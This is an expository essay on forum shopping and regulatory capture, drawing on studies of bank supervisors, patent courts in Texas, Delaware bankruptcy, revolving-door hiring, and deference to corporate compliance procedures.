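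The participants could not pay an adviser for an opinion, ask the regulator for a safe harbour or look for a more accommodating auditor. In Jamal and Tan's experiment, managers reported least aggressively under a vague standard when their auditor cared about principles, but the researchers had chosen the auditor for them.

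## What the choice of adjudicator is worth

Researchers can assign auditors in an experiment, but real companies hire their own. Banks can also choose their regulator, and many plaintiffs can choose their court, which lawyers call forum shopping. According to *Forum Crowding*, an American district judge first used the phrase in a decision in 1952. A competitor had sued Procter & Gamble in New York over a patent, and Procter & Gamble filed its own suit in Texas, which the judge called "forum shopping with a vengeance".

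Choosing an adjudicator helps a party only if adjudicators differ in leniency. Suppose their leniency follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of s, and the party knows how lenient each candidate is. Two candidates picked at random differ by 2s/√π on average, or about 1.13s. The more lenient one is half that distance above their midpoint, so a party that can choose between them gains about 0.56s on average over a random draw. Each additional candidate increases the gain by less than the one before.

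| Candidates | Average gain in leniency over a random draw | Chance of finding one who accepts a treatment that one in five would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.56s | 36% |
| 5 | 1.16s | 67% |
| 10 | 1.54s | 89% |

A vague standard can widen the differences between adjudicators. Suppose auditors have to decide whether a lease transfers "substantially all" of a machine's value, and their thresholds average 90% with a standard deviation of 3 points. An auditor chosen at random has a 16% chance of letting a firm keep a $930,000 lease on a $1,000,000 machine off its balance sheet. A firm that interviews five auditors has a 58% chance of finding one who will. If every auditor applied a 90% rule to the same figures, interviewing more of them would not help the firm.

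Wider differences in leniency also make a longer search worthwhile. If one s of leniency is worth $1 million and each extra interview costs $100,000, the firm profits most by interviewing six auditors, and gains about $770,000 after costs. If one s is worth only $500,000, it profits most by interviewing three, and gains about $220,000. Halving the differences therefore removes more than two-thirds of the profit. If the firm can't observe leniency directly and has to choose by reputation, and reputation has a correlation of 0.5 with actual leniency, the gains in the table fall by half.

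Standards don't always widen the differences between adjudicators, though, as the Australian nursing home inspections showed. Adjudicators can also differ under a precise rule, because they decide how much evidence to demand, how quickly to proceed and how closely to look. Forum shopping may therefore result from vague substantive law or from adjudicators' discretion over procedure.

### Two supervisors for the same bank

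A researcher who wants to measure how much adjudicators differ has to compare them on the same cases. If banks choose their own supervisors, a supervisor who gives good ratings may be lenient or may have better banks. American law removed this problem for many state-chartered banks. They answer to a state and a federal supervisor, and since the mid-1990s the two have taken turns examining them every 12 or 18 months. Congress introduced the rotation to reduce paperwork.

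Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, compared the ratings that federal and state supervisors gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (best) to 5, which summarises the bank's capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Federal supervisors made 62% of the downgrades but only 45% of the upgrades. Switching from a state to a federal supervisor worsened a bank's rating, on average, by about a third of the within-bank standard deviation. A bank that could always have the state supervisor, instead of alternating between the two, would gain half of that difference.

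The two supervisors used the same rating system, so the gap came from how they applied it. It appeared in all six parts of the rating and was largest for management, where examiners probably have the most discretion. This supports the view that vague criteria widen the differences between adjudicators, but the gap in the other parts suggests that vagueness is not the only cause.

Supervisors also differed in their priorities and resources. The gap grew by about half when a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute to state supervisors' concern for the local economy. It was smaller in states that spent more of their budget on training examiners or had more experienced ones. The study found no support for the idea that examiners are lenient with banks in the hope of working for them.

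The gap between state and federal ratings was larger in states where more banks failed, and a bank that the two supervisors had rated further apart in the past was more likely to run into severe trouble later. These correlations suggest that state leniency was harmful and that federal supervisors weren't simply too strict, but Agarwal and colleagues don't claim that they prove cause and effect. The sample also leaves out the weakest banks, since only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination take part in the rotation.

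A bank in the rotation can choose its charter and its state, though not who examines it next. States with more lenient supervisors attracted more new banks. In 2007, the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its charter and came under the Office of Thrift Supervision. The official inquiry into the financial crisis, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, linked the move to the previous regulators' growing scrutiny of Countrywide's property appraisals and their criticism of a risky type of mortgage.

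### The audit opinion a company didn't get

Companies that change auditors after an unfavourable opinion often receive another one from the new auditor. This looks like evidence that shopping for opinions fails, but Clive Lennox, an accounting researcher, showed why it isn't in his 2000 article *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*

Suppose 100 troubled companies each have a 60% chance of an unfavourable opinion if they keep their auditor and a 50% chance if they switch. If all of them switch, about 50 still receive an unfavourable opinion, a far higher rate than among healthy companies, but about 10 avoid one because they switched. To detect this effect, a researcher needs to know how many would have received an unfavourable opinion if they had kept their auditors.

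Lennox used data on listed British companies to predict the audit opinion each would have received if it had made the opposite decision about switching auditors. He estimated that unfavourable opinions would have been more common, and concluded that companies successfully shop for favourable ones. A company can also shop by keeping its auditor, if it does so because it expects a replacement to be stricter.

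Lennox's conclusion depends on how well his statistical model captures why companies switch auditors, since nobody observes the opinion that a company avoided. It also doesn't show that the opinions companies obtained were wrong, because some companies may have left an auditor who was too strict. British auditors decide whether accounts give a "true and fair view", a very broad standard. They also decide how much testing to do, so Lennox's comparison can't separate a generous reading of the standard from a less thorough audit.

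### How East Texas attracted patent suits

The two explanations are easier to separate in American patent law. The same statute applies throughout the country, and a single court, the Federal Circuit, hears the appeals. If plaintiffs strongly prefer one trial court, differences in the written law can't be the reason.

A change to the venue rules in 1988 let patent holders sue most companies in almost any federal district. *Forum Selling* (Klerman and Reilly, 2016) describes the growth in patent suits that followed in the Eastern District of Texas, which has no large city or major technology firm. As late as 2003, the district was not among the ten busiest patent courts. Its share of the country's patent suits reached 13% in 2007, 28% in 2014 and 44% in the first half of 2015. Part of that growth came from plaintiffs splitting their cases into separate suits. In 2010 the district had 10% of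 the suits but 25% of the defendants, because plaintiffs there often sued many companies at once. Congress restricted this practice in 2011, and plaintiffs then sued the companies separately.

Defendants in patent cases rely heavily on summary judgment, in which a judge decides a case or an issue without a trial. Judges in the Eastern District made it difficult to get. They required parties to request permission by letter before filing the motion, but only in patent cases. The studies that Klerman and Reilly collected show large differences between the Eastern District and other courts.

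| | Eastern District of Texas | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Patent cases resolved by summary judgment | 0.8% | 3.7% in all other districts |
| Defendants' success rate on summary judgment that the patent is invalid | 18% | 31% nationwide |
| Patent cases that go to trial | 8% | 2.8% nationwide |
| Jury trials won by the patent holder | 72% | 61% nationwide |

The district also made defendants hand over all relevant documents early, without waiting for a request. This is expensive in a patent case because the defendant usually holds most of the evidence. Plaintiffs could use that cost, and the prospect of a trial before a sympathetic jury, to press for a settlement.

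Plaintiffs could even choose their judge. Most federal courts assign cases at random among their judges, but the Eastern District of Texas assigned them by the town where the plaintiff filed and published each judge's share of each town's cases. In 2006 a plaintiff who selected Marshall from a drop-down menu had a 70% chance of getting Judge Ward, and one who selected Texarkana had a 90% chance of getting Judge Folsom.

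The best-of-n calculation treats each adjudicator's leniency as fixed, but Klerman and Reilly argue that some judges become more favourable to plaintiffs to attract cases, which they call forum selling. Even a few such judges matter, because plaintiffs from the whole country can go to them. Judge Ward said he sought out patent cases, and his colleague Judge Davis said he wanted interesting work. The litigation also brought business to local lawyers, hotels and restaurants. Klerman and Reilly don't claim that the judges were corrupt or that they consciously favoured one side.

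The judges' defenders say that the court attracted cases because it was fast, expert and predictable. Companies accused of infringement should value these qualities too, and they can sometimes choose the court. A company that expects a patent suit can sue first and ask a court to declare that it has done nothing wrong. In 2012 and 2013, companies filed 37 such suits against patent holders based entirely in the Eastern District. They could certainly have filed all 37 there, but they filed only two. Over the same two years, patent holders chose the district for 25% of all infringement suits.

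This is strong evidence that the two sides expected different treatment, though it doesn't show how much the court changed the results. One study of final decisions by judges found that patent holders were not significantly more likely to win in the Eastern District, but a broader study, which included denials of summary judgment, found that they were. Early evidence on appeals suggested that the Federal Circuit reversed the district about as often as it reversed other courts, but a later study found a reversal rate of 55%, compared with an average of 38% for other busy patent districts.

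The Western District of Pennsylvania shows that inviting cases is not enough to attract them. It adopted special rules for patent cases in 2005 and joined a federal programme to develop expertise in them, but it did not change its procedures to favour plaintiffs. It continued to receive between 11 and 39 patent suits in most years.

Procedural discretion therefore explains patent forum shopping better than vague patent law does, but standards often confer that discretion. For example, appeal courts overturn most procedural decisions only for an "abuse of discretion", so the Texas judges could depart from usual practice with little risk of reversal. Klerman and Reilly count this as an argument against standards, because standards give a motivated judge more room to favour plaintiffs. However, the order that let plaintiffs choose their judge was an exact rule with published percentages.

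### Bankrupt companies in Delaware

A large American company that goes bankrupt usually chooses its own court. The venue statute allows a company to file only where it is based or incorporated, or where an affiliate already has a case. But a group with a subsidiary where it wants to file can put that subsidiary into bankruptcy first, and the parent can then file in the same court. The group can thus choose its judge by complying with a precise rule in a way that defeats the rule's apparent purpose.

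The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki argued in *Courting Failure* (2005) that bankruptcy courts competed for these companies. As Klerman and Reilly recount, Delaware's court attracted no large cases in the 1980s but had 87% of them by the end of 1996. In LoPucki's account, it won them by moving quickly and approving what managers and their lawyers proposed. Courts that wanted large cases allowed higher professional fees, let more executives keep their jobs and approved generous retention bonuses. This left less money for creditors.

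Both explanations apply here. Judges have procedural discretion over the timetable, and the substantive law is also vague. It allows lawyers "reasonable" compensation and lets a judge replace managers "for cause". A judge who wants to please the people choosing the court can read those words generously.

LoPucki's most serious charge was that companies reorganised in Delaware emerged in worse condition than those reorganised elsewhere. Of the companies reorganised there between 1991 and 1996, 54% failed within five years, compared with 31% in New York and 14% in other courts. When other courts copied Delaware's practices, their failure rates rose to roughly the same level.

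His critics doubted that the court was responsible for the failures. Robert Rasmussen separated cases in which most creditors had agreed a plan before the company filed from traditional cases, in which the parties negotiated the plan in court. In traditional cases, Delaware's failure rate did not differ significantly from that of other busy districts. Kenneth Ayotte and David Skeel argued that companies already likely to struggle chose Delaware because they preferred a quick, cheap procedure. They also found that companies reorganised there did as well as others, measured by earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation.

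Selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap between Delaware and the courts outside New York. Suppose weak companies fail 60% of the time and strong ones 10%, regardless of the court. Delaware's failure rate would then be 54% only if 88% of its companies were weak, and the other courts' rate would be 14% only if 8% of theirs were. A mix of selection and judicial leniency is easier to believe, but Rasmussen's result leaves little firm evidence that Delaware's judges caused the failures. There is much better evidence that companies chose their court and that courts tried to attract them.

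### When choice rewards good courts

Choosing an adjudicator isn't always gaming. Two companies signing a contract don't yet know which of them will want to sue, so both benefit from naming a competent and impartial court. Klerman and Reilly think this explains why New York, which wanted more commercial disputes, set up a division with expert judges and efficient procedures instead of favouring plaintiffs. Parties can also choose jointly after a dispute begins. If each side may reject one of three arbitrators, the middle one will usually remain, and he is no more lenient on average than one drawn at random.

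The incentives change when only one side chooses the adjudicator. A trademark owner who objects to an internet domain name can normally choose which approved organisation will settle the dispute, and that organisation appoints the arbitrator. Early studies found that the two organisations that came to dominate the market ruled for trademark owners more often than a smaller rival, which closed within two years. Arbitrators who sided with trademark owners also received more cases. A later statistical analysis by Jay Kesan and Andres Gallo found instead that organisations succeeded mainly because they were efficient.

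Letting one side choose the court could still improve the law if most courts were unfair to that side. It can also make courts work harder. LoPucki himself accepted that competition made bankruptcy judges more responsive and their procedures more predictable. Adam Smith believed that justice became quicker in early modern England because common law judges received fees from litigants and competed for their cases. But those courts also made it easier for plaintiffs to win, and Parliament eventually restricted some of the claims the courts had encouraged.

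Bankruptcy falls between joint and one-sided choice. The company files the case, but it often needs a loan to keep operating, and the lender can insist on a particular court. This may prevent managers from choosing a judge who would let them enrich themselves at creditors' expense. A company choosing an auditor faces a weaker check, because investors rely on the audit opinion but managers usually have the most influence over who writes it.

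### Limiting the choice

Venue limits reduce the number of courts a plaintiff can choose from, and random assignment stops the plaintiff from choosing a judge within a court. Neither makes the judges more alike, so a party can still win or lose because of the judge it draws. But under random assignment it can't plan on drawing a lenient one.

Courts themselves have sometimes turned cases away. In the late 1990s many patent holders preferred the Eastern District of Virginia, which was known for its speed. When the cases began to slow the court down, its judges transferred more of them elsewhere and started assigning patent suits across the whole district, so plaintiffs could no longer predict which judge they would get. East Texas then became the favourite. In Philadelphia, a court that had sought to attract mass injury claims changed two practices that critics said favoured plaintiffs, and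 filings soon fell by 70%.

A court is harder to reform from outside when its judges want the cases. Congress specified that courts in its programme to develop patent expertise would first assign cases at random, but the Eastern District of Texas kept its own system. *Predictably Expensive* (Love and Yoon, 2017) found that the district's judges had used their discretion in ways that weakened earlier reforms, and suggested that limiting where patent suits can be filed might be the most effective remedy available.

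Since the Supreme Court's 2017 decision in *TC Heartland*, a patent holder can sue an American company only in the state where it is incorporated, or in a district where it has a regular place of business and has allegedly infringed the patent. The Eastern District of Texas's share of patent suits fell from over 40% to about 10%, according to *Forum Selling and Judge Shopping* (2020), a post on Patent Progress, a blog openly hostile to that court. It is hard to think of another change that could have caused so large a fall.

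But some of the forum shopping moved to the Western District of Texas, where patent holders could still sue the many technology companies with offices in Austin. Those who filed in Waco, in the same district, knew which judge they would get, because only one sat there. *Guest Post by Greg Reilly* notes that this judge at one point had 20% of the country's patent litigation, and attributes the concentration to judges' deliberate efforts to attract patent cases.

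In July 2022 the Western District's chief judge ordered the court to assign new patent suits filed in Waco at random among twelve judges. A plaintiff's chance of getting the Waco judge dropped from near certainty to about one in twelve, and filings there fell. The Eastern District became the busiest patent court again in 2023 and still was in 2025. *TC Heartland* doesn't protect American companies with offices in East Texas or foreign companies, which patent holders can still sue in any district.

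Venue limits and random assignment were therefore each effective against the court they targeted, but plaintiffs could go elsewhere. Jonas Anderson's *Court Competition for Patent Cases*, as summarized by the law blog Written Description (2015), had proposed requiring every federal district court to assign cases at random. Plaintiffs would still be able to choose between districts, but a judge who tried to attract cases would have to share them with colleagues who might not want them.

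Rotation is another way to remove the choice, but the banking study gives some evidence that it can weaken supervision. Before state and federal supervisors began to alternate, both examined each state-chartered bank in every period. Agarwal and colleagues compared banks that moved to the new system with similar banks whose supervision had not changed. The banks in the rotation received better ratings afterwards and reported fewer bad loans. The researchers concluded that the new system was more lenient, because each bank now faced its stricter supervisor only half as often.

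## Whether the regulated can shape the adjudicator's view

A party that can't choose its adjudicator may still be able to influence the one it gets. Random assignment gives little protection against influence that works on every judge or inspector at once and lasts for years. Economists and political scientists call this capture, and it can work through a regulator's interests, her information or her understanding of the standard. A regulator who hopes to work for a bank has an interest in pleasing it. One who depends on the bank for information sees only the figures it chooses to send. One who has learned from bankers what "sound risk management" means will judge banks by the bankers' definition, even if she wants nothing from them and has all the figures.

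### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the theory its modern form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. As in tax lobbying, a few firms have much to gain while each consumer has little to lose. One of his tests used American states' truck weight limits from the 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks competed with them for freight, and farmers wanted high ones. The limits tended to be higher in states where farmers had more trucks, and where trucks threatened railways less because the railways carried goods over long distances.

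Weight limits are clear rules, so Stigler's evidence is about influence over the people who write rules. It doesn't suggest that vague standards are especially easy to capture.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), thought that scholars diagnosed capture too readily. They wanted critics first to say what the public interest requires, in terms specific enough for others to dispute, and then to show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry deliberately acted to bring this about. The fact that a decision pleases an industry is not enough to show capture. In Takáts's model of suspicious-transaction reports, for instance, a lower fine for failing to report would please banks but also help investigators, who would receive fewer useless reports.

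### Jobs after government

The most detailed evidence on the influence of future jobs comes from patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked just over a million American patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. Nearly all of these employers are law firms that file applications for inventors, and they pay much better than the patent office. The cover sheet on the office's letters prominently names both the examiner and the law firm, so each knows who the other is. Supervisors must approve junior examiners' decisions, but they are busy and mostly do so automatically.

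Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them, or roughly 8 to 12 extra patents for every 100 applications. The patent office assigns applications roughly at random within each technical unit, so examiners couldn't produce this result by picking easy applications from firms they liked. Tabakovic and Wollmann also controlled for each examiner's general leniency and each firm's usual success.

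An examiner who received several excellent applications from one firm might still have granted them properly and then applied to work there because of them. To check this, the researchers looked at other firms in the same postal district as the eventual employer, which the examiner might also have hoped to join. Grant rates for these firms were 6.2% to 11% higher. Examiners who later left for private practice were also more generous to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working, while examiners who stayed at the patent office were not. The favouritism was weaker in recessions, when firms hired fewer examiners.

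The patents that examiners granted to their future employers also look weaker. On average, they received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents. Citations are an imperfect measure of a patent's value, but if examiners had granted these patents because the applications were unusually good, the patents should have received more citations.

The main estimate depends on few decisions, because the sample shrinks by only 171 applications when Tabakovic and Wollmann remove those filed by an examiner's own future employer. The estimates for neighbouring firms are somewhat more precise and in the same direction, which makes the result easier to believe. It still doesn't meet the standard that Carpenter and Moss set, because nobody has shown that the law firms intended to influence examiners. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that a tacit understanding, or just a social norm, would produce the same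 pattern in the data as an explicit deal.

Lawyers who enforce American securities law also move to private firms, but their cases point in the opposite direction. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, considered whether an SEC lawyer preparing for a private career might go easy on companies whose law firms could hire him, or fight hard to show how good he is. The data covered 336 lawyers and 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007, according to the abstract of *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*. Overall, the results fitted the second explanation, with some evidence for the first. Treasury & Risk's *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012) reported that lawyers who later joined firms that defended clients against the SEC had been more likely to refer cases for criminal prosecution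 or name chief executives as defendants.

Both findings could be right. A patent law firm benefits directly when an examiner grants its application. A defence firm, however, sells its skill at fighting the SEC, and a government lawyer can demonstrate that skill by being a tough opponent. Tabakovic and Wollmann also compared the same examiner's treatment of different firms, while deHaan and colleagues compared lawyers with different careers. A lawyer could be tough in most cases and lenient in the one involving the firm he hoped to join.

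*Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"* (Hayes, 2015) examined how the study measured job incentives, which are hard to measure because the job a lawyer eventually takes is only a rough guide to the job he wanted when he handled the case. A researcher at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, accepted the study's findings but told The New York Times (*Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*) that no single study could track every way such job moves affect the SEC.

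Senior officials may matter for different reasons. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, considered the research on enforcement staff inconclusive. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) describes work from the same year on the heads of SEC divisions, which warned that moves between government and industry may expose them to cultural biases. A division head who has spent twenty years defending banks may sincerely believe that most of the banks' mistakes are innocent, even if no future job tempts her.

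### Facts that the regulated supply

Regulators need information from the firms they oversee, and much of it improves their decisions. The SEC, for example, must review each listed company's filings at least once every three years. *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the staff send comments when they think a disclosure should be better, and the company can then negotiate over what it has to change. Some of the company's replies will correct misunderstandings, since it knows its business far better than the staff do.

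A firm can mislead a regulator without submitting anything false. Suppose a supervisor asks a bank how much it would lose in a severe recession. The bank runs ten credible forecasts, which average £500 million with a standard deviation of £100 million, and submits the three lowest. Those three will average about £390 million. A supervisor who doesn't know about the other seven will underestimate the loss by about a fifth.

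A rule could stop this kind of selection by specifying the forecast that every bank must use. But the regulator would have to choose that forecast, and the banks would know better than the regulator which candidates made them look safe. Wendy Wagner, an American legal scholar, argued in a 2010 article that interest groups can also gain control over rulemaking by submitting more technical material than the agency or the public can digest, which she called "information capture". Her account, like Stigler's, is about influence over the people who write rules.

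### How company procedures became evidence of fairness

Lauren Edelman's work on American discrimination law describes how employers can shape what compliance is taken to mean. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade employers to discriminate but did not make clear how to comply. Employers responded by setting up equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures and formal evaluation systems, partly to show that they took the law seriously. Other employers copied them, until the procedures seemed a normal part of any well-run organisation.

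Lawyers then advised their clients that such procedures would protect them from liability, and cited the procedures in court. Many judges had managed or represented large organisations before they joined the bench, so they were familiar with the argument. They began to treat having a procedure as a sign that the employer didn't discriminate. Their rulings gave other employers a reason to adopt the same procedures, whether or not the procedures worked. Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, because the law takes part of its content from the organisations it regulates.

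Everyone in this account can be acting in good faith. A personnel manager may sincerely believe in her grievance procedure. The judge mistakenly infers from the procedure's existence that employees can safely use it.

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, in *When organizations rule* (2011), tested the theory on 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999, taking every fiftieth decision under the main employment discrimination statutes from a legal database. Law students with at least 100 hours of training read each opinion and looked for 45 types of company policy or practice. They recorded whether the judge mentioned one, whether he treated it as relevant to the question of discrimination, and whether he deferred to it. A judge deferred if he used the policy as evidence of fairness without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it wasn't.

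The coders distinguished deference from an honest finding that a policy worked. In *Leopold v. Baccarat*, an employee accused her supervisor of harassment. The company's policy required her to complain first to that same supervisor, and didn't promise to protect her from retaliation. The judge acknowledged these defects but ruled for the company, on the ground that "any reasonable policy will do". The coders counted this as deference. They didn't count a case about a dismissed teacher, in which the court carefully checked how the school had applied its disciplinary policy before ruling for the school.

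Deference became more common as the procedures spread. In trial courts, it appeared in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. The researchers found none in appeal court opinions before 1980, but it appeared in almost 30% of them by the mid-1990s.

In *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) returned to the same opinions to test whether deference was associated with the result. Employees won at least something in 43% of cases. The table shows the article's regression estimates converted into odds, controlling for court type, claim type and other features of the case.

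| What the judge did with a company policy | Average number of policies per opinion | Change in the employee's odds of winning something, per policy |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred to it | 0.40 | 67% lower |
| Examined it and found it adequate | 0.22 | 70% lower |
| Examined it and found it inadequate | 0.20 | About 69 times higher |

An untested policy was therefore nearly as useful to the employer as one a judge had examined and approved. If the judge deferred to one policy, an employee with a 43% chance of winning something would instead have had about a 20% chance.

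This association doesn't prove that deference decided the cases. A judge who had already decided for the employer might have mentioned its grievance procedure to support the ruling. An employee with a weak case may also have failed to challenge the procedure, leaving the judge with no reason to examine it. Krieger and colleagues accept that they can't observe a judge's reasoning, but they offer some evidence against deliberate rationalisation. Deference was associated with a larger fall in employees' chances of winning when the judge was liberal. The link remained when they compared opinions by the same judge, and when they looked only at cases in which the law forbids judges to draw inferences in the employer's favour.

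Krieger and colleagues argue that the direction of causation matters less for the wider theory, because even if judges mention company policy as an afterthought, employers and their lawyers read the opinion and learn that an ineffective policy can help them win.

### Compliance for show

Some laws explicitly reward employers for having procedures. Under American guidelines for sentencing organisations, a company that commits a crime can receive a lower sentence if it had an "effective" compliance programme. Krawiec argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that courts can't easily tell an effective programme from an imitation, especially after a violation. A company that profits from breaking the law can adopt a code of conduct and a training course to reduce its liability, then keep breaking the law. Honest companies also have to spend more on compliance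 than they need to, because any large organisation will eventually have a violation and will look bad if its programme was smaller than its competitors'.

Krawiec argued that the law had come to rely on such programmes with little evidence that they reduced misconduct. She did not claim that they are always useless, or that most managers want only the appearance of compliance.

Many legal scholars support leniency for companies with compliance programmes, and Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman gave an economic reason for it in 1997. A company that looks for wrongdoing will find more of it, and will pay more in penalties if the authorities learn what it found. Suppose a company expects two offences a year, the authorities detect 20% of offences, and the penalty is $10 million per detected offence. The company expects to pay $4 million a year. A real compliance programme prevents one offence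 but raises the chance of detecting the other to 60%, which increases the expected payment to $6 million. If the court halves the penalty for companies with programmes, the expected payment falls to $3 million and the company has a reason to adopt one.

But a fake programme would serve the company even better. It prevents neither offence and leaves the chance of detection at 20%, but it halves the penalty, so the company expects to pay only $2 million. Leaving aside what the programmes cost, the real one is the better choice only if courts recognise at least half of the fakes. Krawiec and the supporters of leniency can agree on the incentives and still disagree about how well courts can tell fake programmes from real ones.

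Some procedures do change what employers do. Krieger and colleagues cite research by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), who found that diversity training and evaluations did little for women and minorities, while agreements that held organisations accountable for specific hiring or promotion targets increased the number of women and minority managers. This suggests that a court should ask what a procedure has achieved. A precise target, which is closer to a rule, also worked better than a broad commitment. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an article on Edelman's later book, also asks when symbolic procedures might be effective.

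### The Financial Services Authority before 2008

Britain's Financial Services Authority set broad principles and trusted firms' own controls. For example, firms had to maintain "adequate" financial resources and "adequate" systems for managing risk. In September 2007, customers queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that had funded its growth by borrowing heavily in financial markets. Those markets had seized up the month before. A year later, the government had to rescue much larger banks, including the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS).

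In March 2008 the FSA's internal auditors reported on its supervision of Northern Rock. In 2006 the supervisors had decided to wait three years before their next full assessment of the bank, and had not given it a programme for correcting its risks. The auditors found that too few people supervised the bank, that managers hadn't checked the supervisors' work properly, and that nobody had pressed the bank's directors hard enough about its dependence on market funding.

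Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in 2008, described a more general problem in the *Turner Review* (2009). Supervisors had concentrated on whether banks had the right systems and processes, and had rarely challenged their strategies. They had assumed directors were better placed than regulators to decide how much risk a bank should take. Edelman found something very similar in American courts. A bank's risk committee could reassure a supervisor just as a grievance procedure reassured a judge, even if the committee never stopped a bad loan.

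The FSA's 2011 report on RBS also described sustained political pressure for "light touch" regulation that would keep London attractive to banks. Turner thought a tougher approach would have provoked complaints about heavy-handed supervision. By Carpenter and Moss's test, this evidence suggests capture but doesn't prove it. Supervision fell short of the public interest and suited the banks at the time, but politicians wanted light regulation for their own reasons, including tax revenue and jobs, and many regulators sincerely believed that markets would correct themselves.

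Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, said in March 2009 that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". The official reports give at least as much reason to blame weak supervision as the principles-based approach. A supervisor who visits too rarely and asks too few questions would miss breaches of rules too. Canada's bank supervisor also described its approach as principles-based, and no major Canadian bank failed in the crisis, although Canadian banks differed from British ones in many other ways.

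Detailed rules were also part of the British failure. International capital rules, known as Basel II, set precise formulas for how much capital banks needed, but let banks supply the inputs from their own models of how risky their loans were. The FSA approved Northern Rock's models in June 2007. This lowered the bank's capital requirement, so the following month it announced an increase of about 30% in its interim dividend, shortly before it ran out of funding. A parliamentary commission that investigated the bank HBOS in 2013 concluded that the work of introducing Basel II had also distracted supervisors from the bank's loans and funding.

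The principles still made weak supervision easier. A supervisor who thought Northern Rock borrowed too much from the markets had to argue that its resources were inadequate, against directors who knew the business better and could point to its profits. If a rule had capped such borrowing, even an overworked supervisor could have reported a breach. But the FSA would have had to write that rule in the same political climate, and the banks would have lobbied over the level of the cap.

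### Drafting a rule and applying a standard

The regulated can influence a rule while officials draft it, and they can influence a standard each time someone applies it. Stigler's truck limits and the Basel formulas show that industries also seek influence over precise rules. To blame vagueness for capture, a researcher would have to show that the influence is greater, or does more harm, under standards. Few studies compare the two directly. Tabakovic and Wollmann, for example, studied examiners who all applied the same patent law, so their results can't show whether a more precise law would have reduced the favouritism.

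Edelman's data include cases in which the employee said that her employer had deliberately treated her worse because of her race or sex, and others in which she complained of a hostile workplace. Judges deferred more to company procedures in the cases about deliberate unequal treatment, where they had to infer the employer's intent from indirect evidence, even though in 1998 the Supreme Court made complaint procedures legally relevant to many hostile workplace claims. The difficulty of observing intent may therefore have mattered more than the wording of the law. A precise rule against intentional discrimination would leave judges with the same difficulty.

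Krawiec's example also complicates the case against vagueness. "Effective" is a vague word, but the sentencing guidelines list minimum steps that a compliance programme must include. The list makes the law more predictable for honest companies, and it also shows dishonest ones what to imitate if they want a cosmetic programme.

Patent law could provide a better comparison. Examiners must decide whether a single earlier document discloses the whole invention, which usually leaves limited room for judgment. They must also decide whether the invention would have been obvious to a skilled person, which leaves much more. A researcher could check whether examiners favour their future employers more on obviousness than on earlier disclosure. Independent experts who didn't know which firm had filed each application could reassess a sample of the decisions, so that correct rulings in a firm's favour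 wouldn't be counted as favouritism.

That study would cover only the application of the law. To test the relocation claim, an agency would have to randomly assign a rule to some regions and a standard to others, and researchers would have to record the lobbying over both drafts. They would also have to measure how well each version served its purpose over a long period. Edelman and colleagues found no deference in the appeal courts until about sixteen years after the Civil Rights Act, so researchers running a five-year trial would have concluded that company procedures had no influence there.

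### Cooling-off periods, published reasons and outside review

The usual remedy for the influence of future jobs is a cooling-off period, during which former officials can't deal with their old agency. Former senior SEC officials, for example, can't appear before the agency on behalf of clients for a year. But POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* points out that Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement, could still advise his new colleagues and their clients behind the scenes. The restriction also begins only after an official leaves, although the hope of a private job may affect decisions for years beforehand.

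A longer ban on private work would reduce that temptation, but Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against using their results to argue for one. Some talented people take badly paid government jobs because of where those jobs may lead, and they may work harder for the same reason. If the SEC's toughest lawyers are tough partly to impress future employers, a ban could weaken enforcement. It would also do nothing about influence through information or meaning.

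Agencies can publish the reasons for their decisions so that outsiders can look for favouritism. Researchers needed written opinions to trace Edelman's process, but those opinions did not stop deference from spreading. In *Leopold*, the judge acknowledged the policy's defects and relied on it anyway. Publication may help a lenient interpretation spread, because lawyers can cite the decision in the next case. If an agency published only its conclusion, others would find the decision harder to imitate, but also harder to correct.

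Outside review can be more effective if the reviewer has time to do more than endorse the original decision. Patent supervisors formally review every decision by a junior examiner, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe their approval as mostly a "rubber stamp". Supervisors have their own applications to handle and face pressure to maximise output, and an examiner can overwhelm them by submitting many decisions at the end of a reporting period.

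The formal strictness of review may matter less than whether the regulated can shape the adjudicator's view. For forty years, until the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in 2024, American courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. *Deference Realities* (2026) found no consistent relationship between the deference doctrine in force and agencies' success in court. It suggests researchers look instead at the courts' capacity, including the number of judges and clerks. Agencies might also have changed which cases they fought as the doctrine changed, which would make its effect harder to see in their success rate.

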